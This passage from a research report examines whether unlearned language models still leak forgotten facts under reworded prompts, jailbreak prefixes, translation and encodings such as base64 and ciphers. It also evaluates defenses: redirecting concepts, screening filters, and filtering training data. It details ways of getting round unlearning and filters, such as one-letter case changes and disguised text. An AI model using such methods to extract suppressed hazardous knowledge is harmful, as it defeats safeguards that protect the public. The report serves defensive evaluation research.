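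The TOFU figures are harder to dismiss, since the model had to write the answer and the judge accepted only a full name or a close paraphrase. Even so, some successful prompts hinted at the answer. One unlearned model declined to answer when asked about the genre of Behrouz Rohani, a fictitious author who writes in the "Star Wars genre". When the prompt instead asked which "universe" his work enchants, the model answered Star Wars. For another author, Rajeev Majumdar, a plain question about the usual setting of his novels produced only quotation marks and blank lines. A hypothetical framing produced "South Asian", which a model that had never seen TOFU might well guess from his name.

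In a third case, the correct answer was Karachi, where the author Hina Ameen grew up. The unlearned model gave this answer to the plain question, but the judge scored the reply at 0.20 and did not count it as a leak. The next two prompts both contained the word "Karachi", although the rules forbade giving the answer away, and the judge counted the reply to the second as a leak. The question was therefore recorded as a success for the search, even though the plain question had already produced the answer. Rybak and colleagues checked a sample of the judge's scores by hand and found no false positives among the highest, but this example suggests that the plain-question scores are somewhat too low.

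The study lacked a control model that had never been trained on the material to be forgotten. Reisizadeh and colleagues, who also used a 1-billion-parameter Llama, found that such a control answered 62% of TOFU questions correctly at least once in 128 attempts. The two studies judged answers differently, so 62% is not the right baseline for the 60% reached on SimNPO, but it shows that the baseline could be far above zero. Random sampling of replies had already reached 45% on SimNPO, so most of its leakage did not need a specially crafted prompt. The search made more difference for RMU and refusal tuning.

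Rybak and colleagues also varied the schedule of the search on 200 TOFU questions. The search recovered 47.5% with many prompts over a few rounds, 42.0% with a balanced schedule, and 51.0% with fewer prompts over many rounds. Most successes came early, so trying many different prompts seems to matter at least as much as refining them. A tester who tries dozens of encodings per question would benefit in the same way.

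### What counts as a leak

Gupta and colleagues used a similar search on four unlearning methods and found far more leakage. They asked a 3-billion-parameter Llama about 40 TOFU facts in eight ways, and rewrote and retried prompts that failed. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counted as a leak. Leakage was 72.8% for NPO, 74.7% for SimNPO, 75.3% for AltPO and 84.3% for RMU, compared with 87.5% before unlearning.

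That threshold is low enough for wrong answers to pass. When asked about the parents of the fictitious author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, who are a florist and a game developer, the unlearned model answered that they were an architect and a journalist, and the judge scored this answer 0.739. An answer that falsely gave another author a career in computer programming scored 0.213 and also passed, while a correct answer about the same author scored 0.190 and did not.

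These examples come from the manual check of ten replies, in which the judge found seven leaks and the human annotator six. Moving the threshold would not have helped much, since no cut-off would have matched the annotator on more than eight of the ten replies. The wrong answer about the parents scored higher than five of the six replies that contained the right information. The ten replies were chosen to cover different methods and prompts, so they cannot be used to estimate the error in the overall rates.

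A bigger problem is the lack of a control model that was never trained on TOFU. The answers to some of the 40 questions are easy to guess, such as whether Basil is male or where he was born, given the surname Al-Kuwaiti. NPO's 72.8% would mean a normalised recovery of about 47% if such a control scored 60% with this judge, and 83% if it scored zero.

The correlations between the methods' leakage scores on matching prompts were weak, from −0.02 to 0.29. This suggests that guessing was not the whole explanation, because if easy questions had caused most of the leaks, the same questions should have leaked under every method. But random variation in the replies and errors by the judge would also weaken the correlations, so they do not establish how much knowledge remained.

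The way of asking made a clear difference, as this selection shows:

| Prompt | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System-style instruction | 87.5 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| Direct request | 77.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Completing an encyclopedia entry | 72.5 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 95.0 |
| Step-by-step or summary request | 60.0 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 82.5 |
| Multiple choice | 47.5 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 70.0 |

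The direct requests only told the model to use its training data and give the full factual answer, yet they produced nearly as many leaks as the more elaborate prompts. Gupta and colleagues do not report this judge's score for the plain questions. Part of the gap between these leaks and the methods' excellent forget quality on TOFU, up to 0.999, may therefore come from the different measure and repeated attempts rather than from adversarial wording. The comparison with translated questions calls for the same caution, because they scored those in yet another way and did not rewrite them after a failure.

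Like the code and data formats in an earlier section, completion prompts have the model fill in a missing answer. RMU leaked most under these prompts, on 38 of 40 questions (95%), compared with 33 for a direct request. That difference is too small to show that completion is a particular weakness of RMU.

### Why zero can mean refusal

An unlearned model that has lost its knowledge should still get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. Random guessing would get every question wrong on a test of just 20 questions only 0.3% of the time, so a score of zero means that something is stopping the model from answering.

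*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a score for ARIA, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. A sparse autoencoder breaks the model's activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. A small classifier uses these features to detect whether the model is processing forgotten material, and if it is, ARIA replaces the reply with "I don't know".

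Researchers tested one unlearning method on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, using two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy fell from about 32% to 0.00% on both, while MMLU scores fell by 0.5 and 1.4 points. WMDP accuracy stayed at 0.00% when the researchers obscured keywords, reordered chunks of the question, added examples, assigned the model a role or demanded only the answer. Sampling 64 replies per question raised it to 0.25% on one model, and further fine-tuning did the same.

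This is the strongest negative result for anything like an encoded question, though only for detection. The score of zero suggests that ARIA's detector recognised nearly all of the disguised questions, because the models would have guessed some correctly if it had missed many. The result does not show whether the models could read the questions, since there are no scores for the same rewrites without ARIA. Both models originally scored only about seven points above guessing, so there was little knowledge to recover. It is also unclear how the keywords were obscured and what the score was for each kind of rewrite.

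ARIA's theoretical guarantee has a similar limit. If the replacement reply reveals nothing, then

$$\text{expected leakage} \le \epsilon_f \times L_{\max}$$

where ε with the subscript f is the share of forget-set cases the detector misses, and L with the subscript "max" is the most that one case can leak. The miss rate refers to text like the forget set. A base64 question is not like the forget set, so the detector could miss every one of them without contradicting the guarantee.

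The detector may also respond to the style of a reply rather than its subject. Li and colleagues traced some of its false alarms to features for style, such as answers that open with "The correct answer is". A detector that relied on such openings would catch a disguised question if the reply used one, but might miss a question answered in cipher. This detector does not rely on style alone, since it would then have blocked many more of the MMLU questions.

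ARIA did much worse with the same 1-billion-parameter model on TOFU, where forgotten and retained questions differ mainly in which author they ask about. The overlap with the correct answers fell only from 37.1% to 28.6%. Replacing every reply with "I don't know" would have brought it close to zero, so the detector apparently let many answers through. The tests with altered prompts covered only the cybersecurity questions.

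The model's weights still hold all the knowledge, so anyone who has them can remove the detector. ARIA is suppression by design, like the input filters described earlier, and its score of zero on WMDP measures how well it blocks answers.

### When prompts fail and retraining works

Prompt changes can also fail because unlearning has damaged the model too badly for it to answer. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) put the model Yi-6B through 100 successive unlearning requests with gradient ascent, using scientific abstracts and program code as the forget set. They then compared several ways of recovering its accuracy on that set. Each retraining run used as much text as the forget set contained.

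| Recovery attempt | Accuracy on the forget set |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 78.90% |
| After unlearning | 0.00% |
| Paraphrased input | 0.03% |
| Fixed jailbreak prefix | 0.03% |
| Five examples from the forget set | 0.01% |
| Storing the weights at four-bit precision | 0.00% |
| Retraining on unrelated text | 65.66% |
| Retraining on retain-set text | 75.86% |
| Retraining on the forget set | 78.21% |

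No change to the prompt recovered anything, so a tester who had tried only prompts would have seen a perfect result, even though the model could still be repaired. Base64 prompts would presumably have failed too, since a model that cannot continue plain text will not decode anything.

This result is weak evidence about prompts on a working model. Yi-6B's accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5% to 6.2% with a slightly lower learning rate and otherwise the same setup, so the failure was not limited to the unlearned material. Xu and colleagues call this kind of damage reversible but catastrophic, and conclude that prompts cannot undo it because they do not change the weights.

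Recovery after retraining does not prove that all the forgotten details were still in the model. Retraining on the forget set teaches the same text again, while retraining on unrelated text can restore the general ability to predict English and code, which by itself earns a fair score on this kind of text. The original model scored 65.5% on the retain set, almost the same as the 65.66% the unlearned model reached on the forget set after retraining on unrelated text. Without a control model that was never trained on the forget set, it is unclear how much of that 65.66% comes from specific knowledge. Deeb and Roger's test on facts left out of the retraining is better evidence that facts survive unlearning.

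Models less damaged by unlearning also regained accuracy after unrelated training. In the school-mathematics experiment from *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, described in the previous section, WMDP accuracy rose for five of the six methods. GradDiff was the only one of the five for which MMLU accuracy also rose. Mathematics problems contain no biology, so the gain for the other four more probably came from weakened suppression.

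### How the methods compare

No method comes out best in every test, and the same method can look strong in one and weak in another:

| Method | Where it held | Where it gave way |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | Rewrites, filler text and translation on biology | Prompt search on TOFU (16.5%, or 84.3% with a lenient judge) |
| GradDiff | Rewrites on biology; prompt search on both benchmarks | Little recovery, but a loss of general ability |
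| SimNPO | Prompt search on biology (33%) | Prompt search on TOFU (60%) |
| NPO | Plain questions | Prompt search on biology (60%) and TOFU (36%) |
| Refusal tuning | Plain questions | Prompt search, especially on biology (69% to 93%) |
| ELM | Most translations | Hindi filler text (47% to 59%) |

SimNPO's results depend heavily on the attack. Rybak and colleagues' search raised its score to only 33% on biology questions, but Diamant and colleagues reached 60% with an optimised prefix, also on Llama 3 8B. In Rybak and colleagues' results, the ranking of NPO and SimNPO reverses between the two benchmarks, although their standard forgetting scores are similar. The models also differed in size, so the benchmark may not be the only cause of the reversal.

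Several differences may explain RMU's contrasting results. On biology, RMU trains on many long documents with distinctive vocabulary, and the resulting triggers still work after most rewording. The TOFU forget set that Gupta and colleagues used has only 40 questions about two authors, and RMU had the lowest forget quality of their four methods on it. RMU also made up fluent false answers about those authors, and the lenient judge counted at least one of these answers as a leak.

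GradDiff's resistance is less useful because it comes with damage to the model, which could not produce a sentence when asked about Majumdar's novels. Both the resistance and the damage would carry over to base64. For RMU, tests with prompts that keep the technical terms legible don't show what a cipher would do, because those terms trigger the suppression. The targeted disturbances that Łucki and colleagues placed on the trigger words, and the spelled-out answers that Ye and colleagues tested on other methods, are closer to encoding than anything in the table.

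## What makes forgetting hold across encodings

The surest way to stop a model from answering an encoded question is never to train it on the answer, but developers have to decide that before training. For a finished model, they can add encoded questions to the forget set, redirect the model's internal representation of the subject, or screen its inputs and outputs. Researchers have tested screening on encoded text, though not as a safeguard for an unlearned model. No published work appears to have tested the other approaches against base64 or letter ciphers.

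### Adding encoded questions to the forget set

To make a model forget Carmen Montenegro's genre in more than one form, a developer could add versions of the question in base64, leetspeak and several ciphers to the forget set, along with a data record that lacks the genre. Some examples would ask for the answer spelled out or encoded. Training with gradient ascent or NPO would lower the probability of both "Historical Fiction" and its base64 form, `SGlzdG9yaWNhbCBGaWN0aW9u`.

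Plain-text results are mixed on how widely the effect of such additions would generalize. Peleg and colleagues found that adding reverse questions about the Challenger disaster stopped NPO's leaks on reverse questions. But *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that unlearned models made many errors on the training questions and far fewer on differently worded questions about the same claims. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) counted a fact as known if any of nine paraphrases drew it out, which raised measured accuracy on the forget set by 6% to 28%, depending on the method. Extra attempts explain part of that rise, since the original model's accuracy also went up, by 17%.

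Varying the wording of the questions used for unlearning may not help against ciphers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* used GPT-4o to rewrite TOFU's questions, which mostly follow one template, in different sentence structures. The aim was to make the model suppress the keywords themselves instead of reacting to the template. This should help against paraphrases, which usually keep the name of the author being asked about, but a cipher changes the name too.

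RMU's suppression can depend closely on a word's exact spelling. After training an RMU model on direct questions about the Challenger disaster, Peleg and colleagues asked it ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger", such as which carmaker sells a muscle car of that name. It answered all ten with gibberish. When they wrote "challenger" in lower case, it gave plausible-looking answers, though many were wrong. Because changing one capital letter avoided the trigger, it is less certain that RMU would react to "C4rm3n" as it does to "Carmen".

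No list of examples can cover every cipher. Enciphering the 400 questions in TOFU's largest forget set under all 25 Caesar shifts produces only 10,000 examples, but a million examples of a substitution cipher, each with a different key, would cover only one in every 4 × 10²⁰ keys. Users can also invent a code in the prompt, for instance by giving each author a number.

Training on a sample of keys could still work if the model turns every cipher into the same internal representation of the question. An update that blocks the fact after decoding would then also apply to keys the model had never seen. But the usual training loss doesn't favor this update over one that responds only to particular enciphered strings, which would not apply to new keys. The model must also be able to decode the examples. An 8-billion-parameter model that cannot decode base64 would learn from base64 examples only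 how to respond to noise.

Encoded examples could also damage the model's general ability to decode. If every base64 text in the training data belongs to the forget set, the model can reduce its loss by getting worse at base64 altogether, much as Mistral lost its ability to spell out answers. Encoded questions about the retain set should reduce this risk, because they require the model to keep answering in base64.

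Peleg and colleagues have evidence for this kind of matching in plain text. They paired each retain example with a forget example of the same type, such as two fill-in-the-blank sentences, so the model had to tell them apart by content. Without pairing, the share of Challenger facts that at least one question revealed rose from 4% to 40% for GradDiff and from 12% to 28% for NPO.

A drawback of encoded retain examples is that they give the model practice at decoding. A model that could barely read base64 before unlearning might read it better afterwards, which could make facts that unlearning only suppressed easier to extract. Developers should therefore measure how well the model decodes unrelated text before and after unlearning.

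Broader training does not prevent damage to neighbouring knowledge either. When Llama was trained on the broad set to unlearn all four topics in turn, its score on the most closely related facts, such as the Challenger shuttle's earlier flights, fell from 44.0% to 24.0% with NPO and to 38.7% with JensUn++, the paper's own method.

### Redirecting the concept

Ye and colleagues instead change how the model represents the subject of a question, because the subject stays the same whatever form the question takes. Their method, rank-one concept redirection (ROCR), makes the model treat one person as another. For example, they redirected Stephen King to Donald Trump, so that questions about King draw on the model's information about Trump.

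ROCR edits one matrix, W, in the MLP of a single layer. For each token, the first part of the MLP produces an activation vector k, and W turns k into an output that the model adds to the token's hidden state, its running internal representation. The edit has three steps:

1. Run five chat messages containing "Stephen King" through the model and average the activations at the last token of the name. This gives the vector k with the subscript f, which acts as the name's signature.
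2. Average the hidden states for "Donald Trump" in the same way, and subtract the hidden state for "Stephen King". The difference, R, is the change in output that would turn one person into the other.
3. Add a correction Δ to W so that the signature produces the changed output, while activations from other text produce almost the same output as before.

The correction has an exact formula, so it needs no training:

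$$\Delta = R\,k_f^{\top}P\left(k_f k_f^{\top}P + I\right)^{-1}$$

Here, I is the identity matrix, and P projects onto the directions that ordinary text does not use. Ye and colleagues estimated those directions from 100,000 Wikipedia entries, a step needed only once per model. After that, redirecting one person took 21 seconds, compared with up to 40 minutes for DPO.

For any activation x, the formula simplifies to

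$$\Delta x = \frac{k_f^{\top}P\,x}{1 + k_f^{\top}P\,k_f}\;R$$

The fraction is the share of the redirection that x receives, and it depends on how much x overlaps with the name's signature in the directions that P keeps. If the signature's overlap with itself is 9, the plain name receives 90% of the redirection, while an activation with an overlap of 0.9 receives 9%.

The table shows the probability, in percent, that Llama 3 8B gave to the right answer in the ORT benchmark, before and after the edit.

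| Format | Before | After ROCR | Fall | Largest fall with another method | Fall on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 46.1 | 13.1 | 71% | 58% (refusal tuning) | 3% |
| Spelled out | 42.5 | 30.3 | 29% | 19% (refusal tuning) | 2% |
| Blank | 77.5 | 31.3 | 60% | 53% (NPO) | 8% |
| Multiple choice | 71.5 | 54.0 | 24% | 20% (gradient ascent) | 3% |

ROCR suppressed forget-set answers more than the other four methods in every format and did little damage to performance on the retain set. On Mistral, it lowered the probability of spelled-out answers by 22% on the forget set and raised it by 3% on the retain set. This suggests that ROCR made the model forget the chosen people, whereas NPO made it worse at spelling in general.

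However, the gap between formats remained. On a logarithmic scale, about 27% of ROCR's effect on plain questions carried over to spelled-out answers on Llama 3, close to the 29% for gradient ascent. ROCR causes more forgetting overall, but its effect isn't clearly less dependent on format. This is surprising because ROCR acts on the subject, whose name appears in both kinds of question. Possibly, a partial redirection leaves enough information about the original person for the model to work out the answer letter by letter.

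The edited model answers fluently but wrongly. It named *The Art of the Deal* as King's first published novel and said his family settled in Queens when he was 11. For a request under privacy law, false statements about a real person may be no improvement. The edit also suppresses the facts about King but leaves them in the other layers. A question such as "Who wrote *Carrie*?" would probably avoid most of the redirection because it does not contain his name.

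As with RMU, an enciphered name would trigger ROCR only if the model had decoded it by the edited layer or had written it out in plain text. Otherwise the model would answer about the real King. The matrix processes every token, so the name can end anywhere in the base64 string, as long as some token's activation resembles the name's signature.

Developers could edit a deeper layer to give the model more layers to decode the prompt first, but Ye and colleagues found that ROCR worked best in fairly shallow layers and became less effective in deeper ones. They suggest that an early edit interferes with more of the recall process. Editing several layers might cover both early and late decoding, but with a greater risk of damaging other knowledge. No published work has tested either option with ciphers. Ye and colleagues assumed a weak attacker who asks in ordinary language and does not alter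 the prompt's characters.

Anyone with the weights could check this by running enciphered questions through the unedited model, recording the activations at the layer in question, and putting them into the simplified formula. The model wouldn't need to generate an answer. If the resulting share were close to that of the plain name, the edit would also cover the cipher.

### Screening what goes in and out

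A filter can often handle an encoded question by decoding it first. A program can reverse base64 exactly and quickly try all 25 alphabet shifts. Substitution ciphers and invented codes are harder because the key may appear anywhere in the prompt, in any form. To decode these, the filter needs a language model about as good at following instructions as the one it protects, which adds computation and delay to every request. The filter also has to decode replies, since a user can ask in plain English for an answer in cipher.

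Another option is to train the filter on disguised text. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a screening model for Russian and English trained on eight kinds of disguise, including leetspeak, inserted symbols and text typed on the wrong keyboard layout, which amounts to a fixed substitution cipher. About 8% of the training examples are disguised, and these include harmless texts as well as harmful ones, which should make the filter less likely to flag text just because it is disguised. But all eight disguises were part of the training, so tests on them do not show whether the filter would recognize a disguise it was not trained on, such as base64.

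A filter can also look for encoded text without decoding it. Encoded text has fewer characters per token than ordinary English because tokenizers break up rare strings. In a 613-character example from *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025), GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the plain text into 128 tokens (4.8 characters per token) and a version with each letter shifted three places into 294 tokens (2.1 characters per token). The paper's method flags any prompt whose average number of characters per token is below a threshold.

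The method was tested on about 20,000 English prompts and five altered versions of each. The table gives each tokenizer's threshold and the percentage of prompts the method classified correctly.

| Tokenizer | Threshold | Base64, shift cipher, leetspeak or binary | Reversed text | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
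| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.4 | 99.1 | 99.7 |

For each tokenizer, accuracy was the same on four very different encodings. This suggests that nearly all the errors on these encodings were ordinary prompts that the method flagged by mistake. If each comparison used equal numbers of ordinary and encoded prompts, the false alarm rate was about 0.4% to 1.2%. That is low, but most prompts to a public service are not encoded. If one prompt in 1,000 is encoded and the false alarm rate is 0.8%, only about 11% of the flagged prompts will be encoded.

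Real traffic could also be harder to classify than the test prompts. Programmers have good reasons to paste base64, and long part numbers or unusual names may also break into short tokens. Even unencoded Chinese and Arabic text has few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore first run GPT-2's older tokenizer, which splits such characters into several pieces and so reveals that the text is in another script. They did not test enciphered Chinese or Arabic.

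The method can miss disguises that use ordinary words. A code that replaces every "school" with "apple" leaves the average number of characters per token roughly normal, and so does a plain data record with a missing genre. Light leetspeak is probably also harder to detect than the tested version, which replaced every a, b, e, g, i, l, o, s and t.

A prompt may also hide one encoded phrase in plain text, and the plain text raises the overall average. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest checking a sliding window of a few tokens, since the method works on inputs as short as about three tokens. They give one example but no error rates. With a false alarm rate of 0.8% per window, a prompt with 50 independent windows would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. A rare name such as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti could also fill a whole window.

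Screening may still be the most practical protection for a company that runs its own model, because the company can update the filter whenever a new way to disguise questions appears. But the knowledge is still in the weights, so any encoded question that gets past the filter can bring it out, and users of a downloadable model can run it without the filter.

### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

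A model that never learned a fact can only guess it, whatever the encoding. The main evidence for keeping facts out of training comes from O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models this report used earlier as a baseline for guesses about hazardous biology. The models have 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 550 billion tokens.

Their filter has up to two stages. First, a program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the data, stay in. A small classifier can then identify which of the remaining documents are actually about the subject. The strong version of the filter skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more terms, which is 8.42% of the main training data. In the last phase of training, the filter removed 9.36%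 of documents without the classifier and 4.96% with it.

Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities.

Filtering affects what a model can recall, so a filtered model may decode a question perfectly and still have no fact to retrieve. This is an inference, because O'Brien and colleagues did not ask encoded questions, but results from attacks that change the weights give it strong indirect support.

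The filtered models resisted relearning the subject for up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about it, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not raise their scores. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, disrupts a model's activations on the forgotten subject. If the knowledge were merely hidden in the filtered models, such training would probably bring some of it back.

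A filter that uses a blocklist of English terms won't catch a document in base64 or leetspeak, so the model could still learn from it. Zychlinski and Kainan propose using characters per token to find such text in training data. There is probably little of it on most subjects, and documents in other languages are likely to be a larger gap.

Filtering also does not stop a model from using facts supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. A model that reads base64 could presumably use an encoded abstract too, so an encoded test must not contain the answer. The ability to use supplied facts matters most for models that can search the web. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented the models from using the abstracts, but no combination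 of defenses withstood attackers who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

The main drawback of filtering training data is that developers must choose which subjects to remove before training. If a person later asks a company to delete their data, the company would have to filter it out and retrain the model. Filtering whole documents also removes harmless text in the same documents as the unwanted facts. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering individual tokens gives a better trade-off than filtering documents, becomes more effective as models grow, and works without perfect labels.

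Large models may also lose more from discarded text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that, with enough computing power, models did best with no quality filter, since even poor text was worth keeping. Those experiments did not remove particular subjects, so they are not evidence against a narrow filter for one author or one field. But they suggest that a broad blocklist, which removes one document in twelve, could harm performance more at larger scales.

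There may be a middle course for models that already exist. A developer could unlearn the subject and then train a new model to imitate the unlearned one. The new model would learn only from the old one's outputs, so it should not inherit facts that the old one still stores but suppresses, as long as none leak during training. O'Brien and colleagues cite a proof of concept of this with models of up to 500 million weights. Models that small would be unlikely to read base64, so a test with encoded questions would need a much larger one.
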